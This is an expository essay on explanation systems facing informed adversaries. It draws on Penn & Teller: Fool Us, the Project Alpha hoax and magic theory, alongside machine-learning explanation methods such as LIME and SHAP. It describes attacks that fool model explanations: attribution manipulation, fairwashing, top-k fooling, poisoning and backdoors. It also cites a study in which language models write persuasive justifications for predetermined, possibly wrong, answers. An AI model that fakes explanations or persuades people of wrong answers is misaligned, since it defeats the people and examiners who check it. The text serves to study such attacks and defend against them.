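# Explanation systems facing adversaries who know their methods

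## What it means to explain an adversary's work

An explanation system is a person or program that works out how a result came about and tells somebody. Accident investigators do this for crashes, and a branch of computer science, explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), builds software that does it for the outputs of machine-learning models. The job changes when the result comes from someone who knows the system's methods and benefits if its explanation is wrong. Four roles recur in such cases. The explainer is the explanation system. The subject is what it explains, such as a magic trick, a refused loan or a whole model. The adversary makes or alters the subject, or is the subject, and benefits from a wrong explanation. The recipient gets the explanation and acts on it.

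In the television series *Penn & Teller: Fool Us*, magicians perform for Penn Jillette and Teller, two veteran performers. After each act the pair confer, and Penn tells the magician how they think the trick worked. In *Penn & Teller in a box*, Ravi Pappu asked what software would need in order to explain tricks as the hosts do. He was then chief technology officer of IQT, a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies. He counted 298 acts over the first six seasons, of which 77 fooled the hosts, so they explained the other 221 (74%).

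### Four verdicts

Magicians distinguish the effect, what the spectator experiences, from the method, the hidden means that produce it. The hosts have to work out the method from the effect, and Pappu sorts their verdicts into four types: explained, explained with doubt, partly unexplained and wholly unexplained. Either of the last two counts as a win for the performer. Pappu draws requirements for explanation software from one act for each verdict.

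Jimmy Ichihana cut a deck of cards to exact colours, suits and numbers at high speed. Penn missed some parts of the act and Teller missed others, but between them they caught everything. Pappu concludes that an explainer must be able to replay the whole input, and that several explainers do better than one. He adds that almost nobody could fool a panel of every magician who ever lived. That is true only if the panel's members have different gaps in their knowledge. A performer who studies the panel can look for a gap they share, and no member would know a newly invented method.

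Rokas Bernatonis combined two known tricks, Card to Wallet and Film to Life. The hosts recognised both, told him in code which elements they suspected, and asked whether they were wrong. He said they were right. Here, an explainer must state its uncertainty.

Eric Mead introduced his coin routine as a variant of John Ramsay's Cylinder and Coins, which the hosts had performed on that stage, and correctly predicted that a few moments in it would puzzle them. An explainer therefore needs the history of its field, including how old tricks change. It also needs some way to represent common knowledge, meaning what everyone in a group knows, knows that the others know, and so on without end. Mead built his act on the fact that he and the hosts each knew the trick and knew that the other side knew it.

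Harry Keaton had the presenter, Alyson Hannigan, feel an object inside a box. She said it was a sponge, and he uncovered a small rock. The hosts had no theory and told him he had invented the effect, but it was not entirely new, as its lineage goes back to 1954. Pappu allows for this. The software should detect that a case is unlike those it has handled before, whether the case is truly novel or only new to the explainer. Forcing it into the nearest familiar explanation instead is often what an adversary would like.

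### What the 74% measures

In *Michael Close's "Performing on Penn & Teller's 'Fool Us'" Podcast Interview*, Close, the show's magic consultant, gave Painter and Sarlot several reasons not to read 74% as the success rate of experts against people who try to fool them. The producers look first for a routine that will entertain millions of lay viewers. A long, careful card trick that baffles magicians will probably not get on, and the producers prefer only one card act per episode. They hire 62 magicians a year and air 52. Some acts never aired because the performers argued so much about the verdict. Those performers were presumably disputing a loss, so leaving them out lowers the explained share, while the preference for entertainment over deception probably raises it. We can't tell from the broadcast count which effect is larger.

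Not every performer was a determined adversary, either. In One Ahead's *Penn & Teller Fool Us Whistleblowers*, two of the three anonymous contestants interviewed said that fooling the hosts was not their goal. One of them fooled the hosts anyway. The other put the chance at 5%, assuming Teller fell asleep. Three people are too few to generalize from, and they appeared after the seasons Pappu counted, but some earlier performers probably felt the same way.

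Accounts differ on who decides whether the hosts have explained a trick. Pappu writes that they must explain it to the performer's satisfaction. In Close's account, he and an executive producer listen while the hosts confer, and the decision is final before Penn speaks to the act. Close also says that this part of the show used to be far too chaotic, so the 298 verdicts did not all come from one orderly procedure. Some verdicts were wrong. Piff the Magic Dragon and Simon Coronel both conceded on air, but the hosts later admitted that both had fooled them.

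The format also limits the performer. An act gets about five minutes, the stage offers no way to sneak a prop on or off, and Close says misdirection stops working once a camera frames the action. The owner of a machine-learning model has no such limits. Somebody on the show also knows the method, and without that person nobody could have calculated the 74%. An examiner who studies a bank's lending model usually has no equivalent way to check the answer afterwards.

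### Diagnosis and communication

The division of the work does carry over. Pappu separates two stages, diagnosing how the trick worked and then conveying that diagnosis to the performer in conversation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws much the same division from the social sciences, after surveying more than 250 publications. He treats the search for a cause separately from how people communicate what they found. That search includes abductive reasoning, which means inferring the cause that would best account for an observed effect.

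Three findings about explanation matter more when an adversary is present. Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. A refused loan applicant, for example, wants to know what separated her from someone who was approved. Explanations are also selected, since nobody recites every cause of an event. And they are social, because the explainer fits them to what he thinks the recipient already believes. Selection especially helps a dishonest explainer, who can mislead with only true statements by choosing which causes to mention.

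Miller also reports that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with Pappu's demand for stated uncertainty, but the hosts' approach on the show could help. When they are unsure, they describe the causal explanation they suspect and invite correction, without quoting a percentage. Inviting correction is less useful outside television, because the person best able to correct the explanation may want it to be wrong.

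The hosts also have to speak in code, because speaking plainly would give the secret to the audience. Pappu notes that they follow the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims of relevance, quality and quantity but deliberately break the one against obscurity. The code works only if the performer can understand it, and Close calls it hopeless with performers whose first language is not English. In one episode, Alexandra Duvivier misunderstood Penn's coded account and at first agreed that she had not fooled them. Teller then spoke to her more plainly backstage and found that the hosts had been wrong about her method, an error the misunderstanding had hidden.

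### When the roles come apart

On *Fool Us*, the performer is both adversary and recipient, so a wrong explanation is nearly harmless because the recipient already knows the truth. In most cases that matter, the recipient does not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, with adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. Its main example is a bank that must explain why it refused a loan. Because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, the bank has a strong incentive to make the decision look unassailable and no incentive to offer real insight.

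| Case | Subject | Adversary | Explainer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fool Us* | the trick | the performer | the two hosts | the performer |
| A bank explains its own refusal | one decision of the model | the bank | software that the bank runs | the applicant |
| An outside examiner investigates the bank | the whole model | the bank | the examiner | a regulator or court |
| A stranger submits a doctored photograph | the label a classifier gives it | the stranger | software that the operator runs | the operator |

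The bank that explains its own refusal is the worst of these cases for the recipient, because the adversary owns the model, chooses the explanation method and runs it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in this situation, even if they are useful to a developer.

### How software explains a model

A machine-learning model is a function that a program has fitted to examples. A lending model, for example, takes numbers that describe an applicant and returns a score, using a rule that no person wrote. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the others, developers rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes once the model is finished. It usually covers a single decision, because no general method can summarise everything a complicated model does. The most common form is an attribution, which scores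 each input feature by its share in the output.

A gradient map is an attribution that uses calculus. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky". For each pixel, the software calculates how fast the husky score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and it shows the large values as bright spots. This requires the model's derivatives, which normally means access to its internals. An explainer without that access can differentiate a stand-in model, but the stand-in may be a poor copy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) tried this on classifiers that used at most ten known features per input, and the stand-in's gradients missed more of those features than the paper's proposed method did.

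That method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), recovered over 90% of them. LIME needs only the model's answers, though it needs a great many of them. To explain why a classifier filed a newsgroup post under "atheism", the software

1. makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted;
2. collects the model's probability of "atheism" for each copy;
3. gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original;
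4. fits a simple weighted sum *g*, limited to a handful of words, that reproduces those probabilities as well as it can.

The fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where f is the model, g is the fitted model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of words still present in it, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution. For photographs, the software greys out patches instead of deleting words. Many of these copies look like nothing in real data, which makes them off-distribution queries.

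The newsgroup classifier scored 94% on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on freshly collected web pages.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students looked at the same pictures twice, so the second look may account for some of the change. The classifier was bad, but LIME's explanation of it was faithful, meaning it matched how the classifier produced its results.

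SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among players. Take a lending model with two features and an average score of 50. For one applicant, the expected score is 40 if only her income is known, 45 if only her debts are known, and 20 if both are known. If income is added first, it accounts for −10 and debts for −20. If debts are added first, they account for −5 and income for −25. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving income −17.5 and debts −12.5, which add up to the full drop of 30. The calculation requires the model's output for inputs with some features "missing". SHAP software commonly fills these in with values from other people's records, which can produce applicants who could not exist. A model with *d* features has 2ᵈ combinations of known and missing features, so the software usually has to approximate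 when there are many features.

### Attacks and accidents

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. This is an attack on the prediction, and anyone who knows the right answer can see that the label is false. An attack on the explanation can leave the label alone. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* describes *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*' 

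own algorithm, AttaXAI, which makes small changes to an image until the attribution looks the way the attacker wants, while the classifier's output hardly moves. It needs only the classifier's output scores and the explanation map, so an outsider can run it. A test of the classifier's accuracy would show nothing amiss.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, extend the idea to settings where a person sees the explanation along with the label. An attacker may then want both a false label and an explanation that makes it plausible. Other attacks change the model itself. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists data poisoning (corrupting the training examples), direct manipulation of the model, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a planted behaviour.

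An adversary can also manipulate the recipient without changing the model or the diagnosis. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model writes a short explanation for an answer fixed in advance, right or wrong, in a prescribed style of reasoning and presentation. A second language model rates how trustworthy each text seems, and the researchers discard the weakest. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a system that discusses explanations with its users raised their comprehension, acceptance and trust. That study treats higher trust as a success, but in *When AI Persuades* it is the harm, so a rise in trust alone cannot show that an explanation is good. One sensible precaution is to keep Pappu's two stages separate in the software. In the first version of the explainer in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model handles the conversation, but ordinary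 code runs the chosen explanation method on the actual model, which lowers the risk that the language model invents the explanation.

Many explanations go wrong without an adversary. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this and other steps leave its results uncertain. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model that explains its answers in sentences can justify one answer by the presence of a dog in an image and another by the absence of any dog in the same image. The researchers searched for these contradictions, but nobody had planted them.

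An accidental error and a deliberate one can look identical, but they need different checks. Random error tends to show up when the explainer reruns the method and gets a different answer. Rerunning may not reveal a deliberate error, because a bank that has tuned its model to yield a harmless attribution can get the same attribution on every run.

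## Establishing what the adversary knows

A bank can tune its model to pass a check only if it knows what the check is, so an explainer should write down what the adversary knows before choosing a method. Security engineers call such a document a threat model. It also covers what the adversary wants, what he can change and what limits he must respect.

### What there is to know

The name of the explanation method is usually the easiest thing to find out. An examiner's manual may give it, and anyone can download the code for LIME or SHAP and practise against it. The settings are harder to get. For LIME they include how many altered copies the software makes, how fast the weight π falls with distance from the original, and how many words the fitted sum may use. SHAP software also needs reference data, which are other people's records that it uses to fill in "missing" features. LIME alters its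 copies at random, so its result also depends on the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Someone who has the seed, the settings and the original input can generate the same copies in advance.

The adversary may also know the model. A bank knows its own model, for example, but a stranger who submits a doctored photograph usually doesn't know the model that will process it. Knowing the model can mean knowing its architecture (how its parts connect), its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or the examples it learned from. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) reports an attempt to distort a model's explanations by altering only its training data. The attack worked in some settings, but it failed when the victim trained on a different type of graphics card or took the examples in another order. An adversary who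 relied on it would need to know both the type of card and the order of the examples.

The adversary may also know how the recipient reads the explanation. Suppose a loan officer reads only the three highest-scoring features. An adversary who knows this can hide an embarrassing feature by pushing it down to fourth place, without removing it from the explanation. *SoK* (2024), Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, describes a similar aim called top-k fooling, where the attacker tries to drive the k most important features out of the top k.

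The adversary also has to know what the recipient considers normal. Noppel argues that a forged explanation could expose the manipulation if it closely matches the parts of an image that experts have marked as the ones that ought to matter, because honestly trained models don't necessarily produce such explanations.

### Black-box, gray-box and white-box adversaries

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), sorts them by how much the attacker knows about the system. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). Black-box attacks assume little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between.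 For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or know both but not the training data.

Those definitions concern the machine-learning system as a whole, but an explainer also has to ask what the adversary knows about her own procedure. A black-box adversary sees at most her outputs, a gray-box adversary knows part of the procedure, and a white-box adversary knows all of it.

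A stranger who uploads a doctored photograph and sees only the classifier's scores and a heat map is a black-box adversary. He can still do damage, because the AttaXAI attack needs only those outputs. A bank is a gray-box adversary if it knows that the examiner uses SHAP but not which customers' records she will use as reference data. When the bank explains its own refusals, it is a white-box adversary, because it chose the method and settings and runs the software.

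The literature on explanations also uses "white-box" and "black-box" to describe the explainer's access to the model, rather than the adversary's access to the explainer. A white-box explanation, such as a gradient map, is computed from the model's internals, while a black-box explanation, such as one from LIME, uses only the model's outputs. An adversary can therefore have white-box access to a black-box explanation method, as a bank does when it runs LIME on its own refusals.

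Noppel and Wressnegger's table of published attacks includes five papers on fairwashing, the practice of making an unfair model look fair, and four of them are labeled black-box. The label describes the explanation method under attack, but it is easy to misread as describing the adversary, who controls the entire system in all four papers. Noppel also uses "white-box" for an adversary who knows the model. By that definition, a bank is a white-box adversary even when it has no idea what the examiner will do.

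### The threat model as a formula

Noppel and Wressnegger write the adversary's task as an optimisation problem:

min over A(K) of obj, subject to ω₁(…) ∧ … ∧ ω_N(…)

Here A is the adversary, treated as a procedure, and K is the knowledge it uses. A(K) is the procedure's output, which may be an altered input x̃, an altered model θ̃ or an altered system S̃ (the model and the explanation software together). The objective, obj, is a number that shrinks as the adversary gets closer to what they want, and "min" means they look for the output that makes this number smallest. Each ω is a constraint, N is the number of constraints, and ∧ means "and", so the adversary must satisfy all of them at once.

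The objective depends on what he wants to change. He can alter the explanation and leave the prediction alone, alter the prediction and keep the explanation looking normal, or alter both. A bank that wants to keep its lending decisions while showing applicants some harmless explanation r would minimise

obj = L + d(h̃, r)

where h̃ is the explanation that the altered system gives, d measures the distance between two explanations, and L is a penalty that grows as the predictions get worse.

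The constraints on the adversary depend on what he alters. For a photograph, the usual constraint is d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, which keeps the altered image x̃ within a small distance ε of the original x. For a model, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey describes two constraints. A manipulated model is ε-accurate if its accuracy on test data is at most ε below that of an honest model, and ε-agreeing if the two models give different answers on at most a share ε of inputs. The second constraint can be much stricter. Two lending models that are each right 90% of the time could disagree about 20% of applicants if they make their mistakes on different people. An examiner who tests only accuracy therefore leaves the bank more room to manipulate its model than one who also compares its decisions with those of an earlier model.

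Noppel later added the training data as a fourth thing the adversary may alter. He also points out that control of the system isn't strictly a greater power than control of the data, because someone who runs the system may be unable to touch training data that another party holds. It makes sense to list an adversary's powers separately, then, without trying to rank him on one scale. For an outside examiner of a bank, an invented but typical threat model might look like this:

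| Entry | What the examiner writes down |
|---|---|
| Objective | The bank wants the applicant's district to look unimportant |
| Powers | It can replace the model and the software that answers her queries |
| Constraints | It must approve roughly the same people as before, or its own staff would notice |
| Knowledge of the method | It knows that she uses SHAP, and with which settings |
| Knowledge of the reference data | It knows how she chooses records, but not which ones she will choose |
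| Knowledge of the seed | None, because she draws it on the day |
| Knowledge of the recipient | It knows that the regulator reads only the top five features |

K can include the explanation method and its parameters, but the formula does not represent whether the explainer knows what is in K, or what she would do differently if she did.

### How much to assume

The examiner will often have to guess at the knowledge entries. Cryptographers faced the same difficulty. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher not depend on the secrecy of the system, which could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Under this requirement, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret, and users can easily replace it. For an explainer, the principle means designing for an adversary who knows the method, the code and the settings, and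 who lacks at most a small secret that is easy to change.

One reason to assume that the adversary knows an explainer's methods is that she rarely learns what he has found out, and each explanation she gives him is another clue. He can sometimes succeed without full knowledge, too. NIST describes attackers who build an attack on a different model, one they can fully inspect, and then use it on the target. NIST also says the field has a history of publishing defences that researchers had tested only against fairly weak adversaries and that stronger attacks then broke.

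Always assuming the worst about what an adversary knows can be far too pessimistic. NIST says that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and calls black-box attacks the most practical. An examiner who always assumes the worst may reject a method that would have caught most of the dishonest banks she meets. Noppel's poisoning experiment, for example, assumes the attacker knows which graphics card the victim owns, which few outsiders would. But an explainer who relied on that ignorance would become vulnerable if a job advert mentioned the card.

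A workable compromise is to assume that the adversary knows everything that would be hard to change after a leak. The explainer can then treat a random draw as unknown to him, as long as she makes it after he has committed to a model. She can still report results against weaker adversaries if she states which adversary each result applies to.

### Knowing what the other side knows

What an explainer should do also depends on whether the adversary knows that she knows. A fact is private knowledge if only one party knows it, and mutual knowledge if everyone does. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

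People can't check infinitely many levels one at a time. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how they can still have common knowledge of a fact. Common knowledge rests on some state of affairs, such as a public announcement, that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe the announcement took place. The announcement gives everyone reason to think that everyone else has reason to believe this too. It also gives everyone reason to believe the fact.

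The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He starts with the possible states of the world and, for each person, groups the states that she can't tell apart. She knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the actual state. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the actual one by moving through overlapping groups, whichever people they belong to.

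Suppose the fact is that an examiner uses LIME, and there are three possible states:

1. she uses LIME, and the bank hasn't heard;
2. she uses LIME, and the bank has heard through a leak;
3. she uses another method, and the bank hasn't heard.

The examiner can't tell state 1 from state 2, because she doesn't know about leaks. The bank can't tell state 1 from state 3. In state 2, both sides know that she uses LIME, so her use of it is mutual knowledge. But it isn't common knowledge, because she considers state 1 possible, and in state 1 the bank would consider state 3 possible, where she doesn't use LIME.

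In state 2, the examiner will take a harmless LIME result as good evidence, although the bank may have prepared it. If she learns of the leak, she should trust the result less or switch methods. If the bank learns that she knows, it will expect the switch.

Eric Mead's coin routine on *Fool Us* involves mutual, common and private knowledge. Mead and the hosts all knew John Ramsay's Cylinder and Coins before he began, so the standard trick was mutual knowledge. His opening remarks about it were a public announcement in Lewis's sense, and they made it common knowledge that all three men knew the trick. Pappu quotes the hosts telling Mead "we know you and we know this trick". Mead's handling at the few moments where he departed from the standard trick remained private knowledge.

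Because of this common knowledge, Mead couldn't expect Ramsay's handling to fool the hosts, who knew it and were watching for it. The hosts could work this out, and Mead could foresee that they would look for changes. He still fooled them, because people can know that a trick has changed without knowing how. Those on stage probably needed only two or three levels of this reasoning, not an endless series.

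### What a shared field is good for

Mead and the hosts could reason about each other like this because they had studied the same tricks. Shared knowledge shortens the explainer's search. The hosts could start from Ramsay's version and look only for departures from it, instead of considering every way to make a coin vanish. Shared knowledge also shortens the explanation, because one technical term in the hosts' coded remarks can stand for a whole method.

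The adversary also benefits, because he can predict which methods the explainer will consider. Researchers who attack explanations choose their targets in a similar way. Noppel studies GradCAM, a heat-map method for image classifiers, partly because it is widely used. He counted 36,871 citations for it on Google Scholar in February 2026, compared with 30,255 for LIME. A dishonest model owner can look up the same numbers. A popular method gives the examiner well-tested software and results the recipient can probably read, but it is also the method the owner is most likely to have prepared for.

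### A game with two methods

A small game shows what this foresight is worth. A performer uses either an old method or a new one, and the explainer has time to test only one of them. She is right if she tests the one he used. Fooling her is worth 1 to him, and the new method costs him 0.4 whether or not it works. His payoffs are:

| | She tests the old method | She tests the new method |
|---|---|---|
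| He uses the old method | 0 | 1 |
| He uses the new method | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If she always tested the old method, he would always use the new one, and she would then want to switch. The equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, requires both to choose at random.

Let q be the probability that she tests the old method. The old method then earns him 1 − q on average, and the new one earns him 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q), which is q − 0.4. He is willing to mix only if these are equal, which gives q = 0.7. She is willing to mix only if both tests are equally likely to be right, so he must use each method half the time. She is therefore right half the time, and he earns 0.3 on average.

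For any cost c of the new method between 0 and 1, she tests the old method with probability (1 + c)/2, and he still chooses each method half the time. In equilibrium, a higher cost lowers his earnings but doesn't make her right more often.

If he learns that she tests the old method 70% of the time, he gains nothing, because both of his methods still earn 0.3. If he learns which test she will run on the night, he fools her every time and earns 0.72 on average. She can therefore publish the 70% as long as she keeps each draw secret, much as Kerckhoffs's system can be public if the key is secret. The white-box assumption stops being useful when it has the adversary know her next choice, because both of her options then fail and it can't help her choose between them.

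The tester can even benefit from publishing how often she tests each method. Suppose she commits to testing the old method 69% of the time. The adversary then scores 0.31 with the old method and 0.29 with the new one, so he uses the old one, and she is right 69% of the time. This works only if he believes her. Once he is using the old method, she would like to test it every time, and if he suspects that she will, he has reason to switch.

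The numbers are invented, and real hosts can consider more than one method per act. The game also assumes she knows both methods exist.

### Project Alpha

A parapsychology laboratory in St. Louis lacked that kind of knowledge when two young magicians set out to deceive it. James McDonnell, the founder of an aircraft company, funded the McDonnell Laboratory for Psychical Research at Washington University in 1979. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha* puts his gift at $500,000. The laboratory's director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was interested in people who claimed to bend metal with their minds. Steve Shaw, 18, and Mike Edwards, 17, volunteered separately as metal-benders. Both were secretly working with the magician James Randi.

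Randi had openly offered the laboratory his help. Lance Storm, a colleague of one of the laboratory's researchers, writes that Randi suspected the staff wouldn't detect the fraud on their own and doubted they would take his advice. Storm's account appears in the prologue to Phillips's *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), an archive of articles on the affair.

The best account of the clues they missed comes from Stanley Krippner, who was president of the Parapsychological Association when the hoax became public. In a review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, Krippner (2016) counts 13 early sessions over three visits, all open to trickery. The staff had deliberately kept the controls loose to find conditions in which the two could show what they could do. Randi himself had recommended in a letter that the staff start with loose controls and tighten them gradually.

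At night, Shaw and Edwards climbed in through a window and left apparently psychic effects for the staff to discover in the morning. Phillips guessed this and told a colleague that "a couple of young rascals" had come in by the window. His threat model had no objective for the adversary, so he could see no real motive for a break-in and dropped the idea without telling his staff.

At a convention in August 1981, Phillips showed a film of Shaw and Edwards alongside a tape of similar effects that Randi had sent him. Experienced parapsychologists were sceptical. The laboratory then imposed strict controls, the effects disappeared, and the work with Shaw and Edwards ended in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference on 28 January 1983. A CIA document from that year records the date.

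Accounts differ on how long the deception lasted. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, the pair fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments. Phillips maintains that the staff made mistakes at first but then took Randi's advice, and that their later experiments were free of fraud. In a 1983 letter quoted by Krippner, Randi complained that Phillips had ignored his warnings until the 1981 convention and tightened the controls only when Randi insisted. Everyone involved had a reputation to protect, but Phillips and Randi agree that the controls became strict after a magician explained what was wrong with them.

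The strict controls look less impressive if the magicians, Shaw and Edwards, had stopped trying. Krippner thinks they may have grown tired and wanted someone to catch them. He visited in February 1982 with the parapsychologist William Braud. Through a one-way window, Braud saw one of them handling what looked like an invisible thread, and both visitors concluded that the pair were part of a hoax. Nobody asked Shaw and Edwards directly whether they were magicians working for Randi, though Randi says they had instructions to confess if anyone did.

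Another case Krippner describes is better evidence for the value of field knowledge. The Scottish parapsychologist John Beloff and his colleague Deborah Delanoy were testing a young man who claimed to bend metal inside a sealed cube. The cube seemed intact to them, but Randi examined it and reported that someone had taken it apart and put it back together. Once he told them, the researchers could see how. He then made an identical cube fraud-proof, and the young man never managed to bend the metal in it.

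In 1983 the Parapsychological Association resolved that researchers who study apparent psychic effects should have a magician present or consult one. The sociologist Harry Collins thought that requiring a magician in the room would hold up research too much. He suggested that experimenters challenge magicians to produce the same effects under the experiment's planned controls.

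## Weighing candidate explanations the adversary has foreseen

Consulting a magician gives the explainer a longer list of methods to consider. She still has to pick one, and an adversary who knows her list can use a method that isn't on it or steer her towards the wrong entry.

### Working back from the effect

Rensink and Kuhn (2015), in *A framework for using magic to study the mind*, point out that magicians can usually produce any effect by several methods, and that any method can help create different effects. A chosen card may turn up in a magician's pocket because he put a duplicate there before the show, or because he hid the card in his hand and carried it there. He can also use the second method, hiding an object in his hand, to make a coin vanish. An explainer who sees only the effect can therefore rarely tell which method he used.

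An applicant's debts and her short employment history might each explain why a bank's model refused her. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) shows why this matters when interests conflict. Some explanations consistent with a decision make it look benign, and others make it look malign or mistaken, so whoever picks the explanation influences whether the person checking the decision will accept it. A decision-maker that also writes the explanation can choose the two together.

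Some magicians start with materials and techniques and build up to an effect, while the explainer works in the opposite direction. In Adam Grace Magic's *How to Create Magic Tricks (Part One)*, a magician recalls finding a small device in a mall that played music from an MP3 player through a car radio. He knew he had a method before he had a trick to use it in.

Others start from the effect. *Creating New Magic* (Bayme, 2013) puts this first among three ways to invent a trick. Bayme's example is a chameleon that appears in a shoebox, and he says there are only so many ways to do it, such as loading the animal secretly or having it inside from the start. In *The Steps of Creating a Magic Trick*, Burch says the effect sets the parameters, which then determine the method. He wonders whether magicians who invent tricks to sell work differently from those who invent tricks to perform. David Jonathan,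 in The Jerx's *Creating Magic*, uses both approaches and calls them complete opposites. These accounts from working magicians show that "bottom-up" is wrong as a general description, though they are too few to show how common each approach is.

A magician who starts from an effect searches for methods much as the explainer does, but he can use any method that works, while the explainer has to find the one he used. Burch says he knows several methods for everything he performs and chooses the best. A magician can also change the effect if no method suits it.

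### One trick, two histories

Logicians who study conjuring describe a trick as two parallel sequences of events. The effect sequence is what the spectator believes is happening, and the method sequence is what the magician knows is happening. Both are easy to follow in Martin Gardner's Turnabout.

The magician needs ten identical coins and a sheet of paper with a triangle drawn on it. He arranges the coins in a triangle that points towards the spectator. Coin A is at the tip, B and C form the second row, D, E and F the third, and G, H, I and J the last.

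1. He shows her the triangle. She can see everything, and her belief about it is correct.
2. He slides the paper over the coins. She is still right, but she now relies partly on memory.
3. He draws the paper back to show the top two rows, as if to remind her which way the triangle points.
4. He slides the paper forward again and secretly takes G and J with it, from the ends of the last row to the ends of the second. She believes the triangle is intact, but the coins now form a W.
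5. He turns the paper through 180 degrees and carries A around to the other end. The coins under the paper now form a triangle that points away from her.
6. He pulls the paper away, and the triangle seems to have turned with it.

Let ψ be what the spectator now believes because she sees it, and Φ what she expects because of what she remembers. She finds the situation impossible when

believes(ψ) ∧ expects(Φ) ∧ ψ = ¬Φ

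where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In step 6, ψ is that the triangle points away from her, and Φ is that it points towards her. Examining the coins more closely won't help, because they really do point away. Her mistake is in Φ. It entered in step 4, when nothing surprising had happened and she had little reason to watch closely.

What would have exposed the difference between her belief and the truth depends on the stage of the trick:

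| Relation between belief and truth | Where it occurs in Turnabout | What would expose the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The paper drags two coins, which looks almost like paper moving alone | Looking harder |
| Perceptual equivalence | The paper hides a W that she takes for a triangle | Lifting the paper |
| Structural equivalence | The final triangle looks like the original one turned around, but its coins are in different places | Comparing each coin with a record of where it was |
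| Congruence | The opening triangle is just what she thinks it is | Nothing, because her belief is correct |

The relations that best withstand scrutiny come at the beginning and end of the trick, when the spectator is likely to look hardest, and the weak ones come in the middle. An explainer who examines only the finished effect is therefore looking where the magician has prepared best. This is a good reason for Pappu's requirement that explanation software be able to replay the whole input. If the spectator had marked the coins beforehand, she could see at the end that only three had moved, and the method would be fairly obvious, but she would have to mark them before knowing what the trick is.

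*Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) develops a logic of deceptive actions and applies it to the French Drop, a trick in which the magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it in the left. Icard and Fervari distinguish dissimulation (hiding something true) from simulation (presenting something false). The magician dissimulates by hiding the coin in her left hand and simulates by pretending to pass it. The logic represents what people observe separately from what they believe, because someone can have an event in view without forming any belief about it. There are four types of action, each either genuine or deceptive and either verbal or visual, and each type changes what the audience believes or observes.

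Dissimulation can keep the true method off the explainer's list of candidates, and simulation can add a false one. She may need to correct both problems, since ruling out the false method doesn't reveal the true one.

### How tricks defeat informed spectators

The philosopher Jason Leddington argues that a magician must cancel every explanation the audience might consider. For example, when David Copperfield appears to fly, he passes through metal hoops to counter the idea that he is hanging from wires. In *Performing Deception*, Rappert (2022) objects that this standard would exclude most of the effects he has met in books, on DVDs and at conventions. Those effects often counter a few likely explanations, but few counter every possible one. The remaining explanations may not help a spectator much, because the performer has to cancel only the ones the spectator will think of. The performer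 also chooses the demonstration that cancels them, as Copperfield does with his own hoops.

Performers don't always foresee spectators' thinking correctly. Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025) write in *Expertise in magicians* that magicians are often reluctant to hide small objects in their sleeves because the public knows about that technique. They also describe earlier experiments on forcing, which means secretly steering a spectator's choice. Magicians predicted remarkably well how often people would choose a card placed where they were likely to take it. With another force, the Criss Cross, they thought the delay between the deceptive move and the spectator's pick mattered most, but it made no difference.

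In Kuhn and colleagues' survey of 197 magicians, watching the audience's reactions was by far the most common source of feedback, and questionnaires and focus groups were rare. A magician can learn from reactions that a trick works without learning why. An adversary can work with this limited feedback, because he doesn't need a correct theory of the explainer to keep using whatever fools her.

A performer can also plant a false solution. The psychologists Cyril Thomas and André Didierjean tested this in *Magicians Fix Your Mind* (2016). Before a card trick, they exposed participants to the idea that the magician could influence a spectator's choice with his gestures. Although this explanation was unlikely and the real method was more obvious, a single exposure could prevent participants from finding the real method, even when the researchers invited them to look for an alternative.

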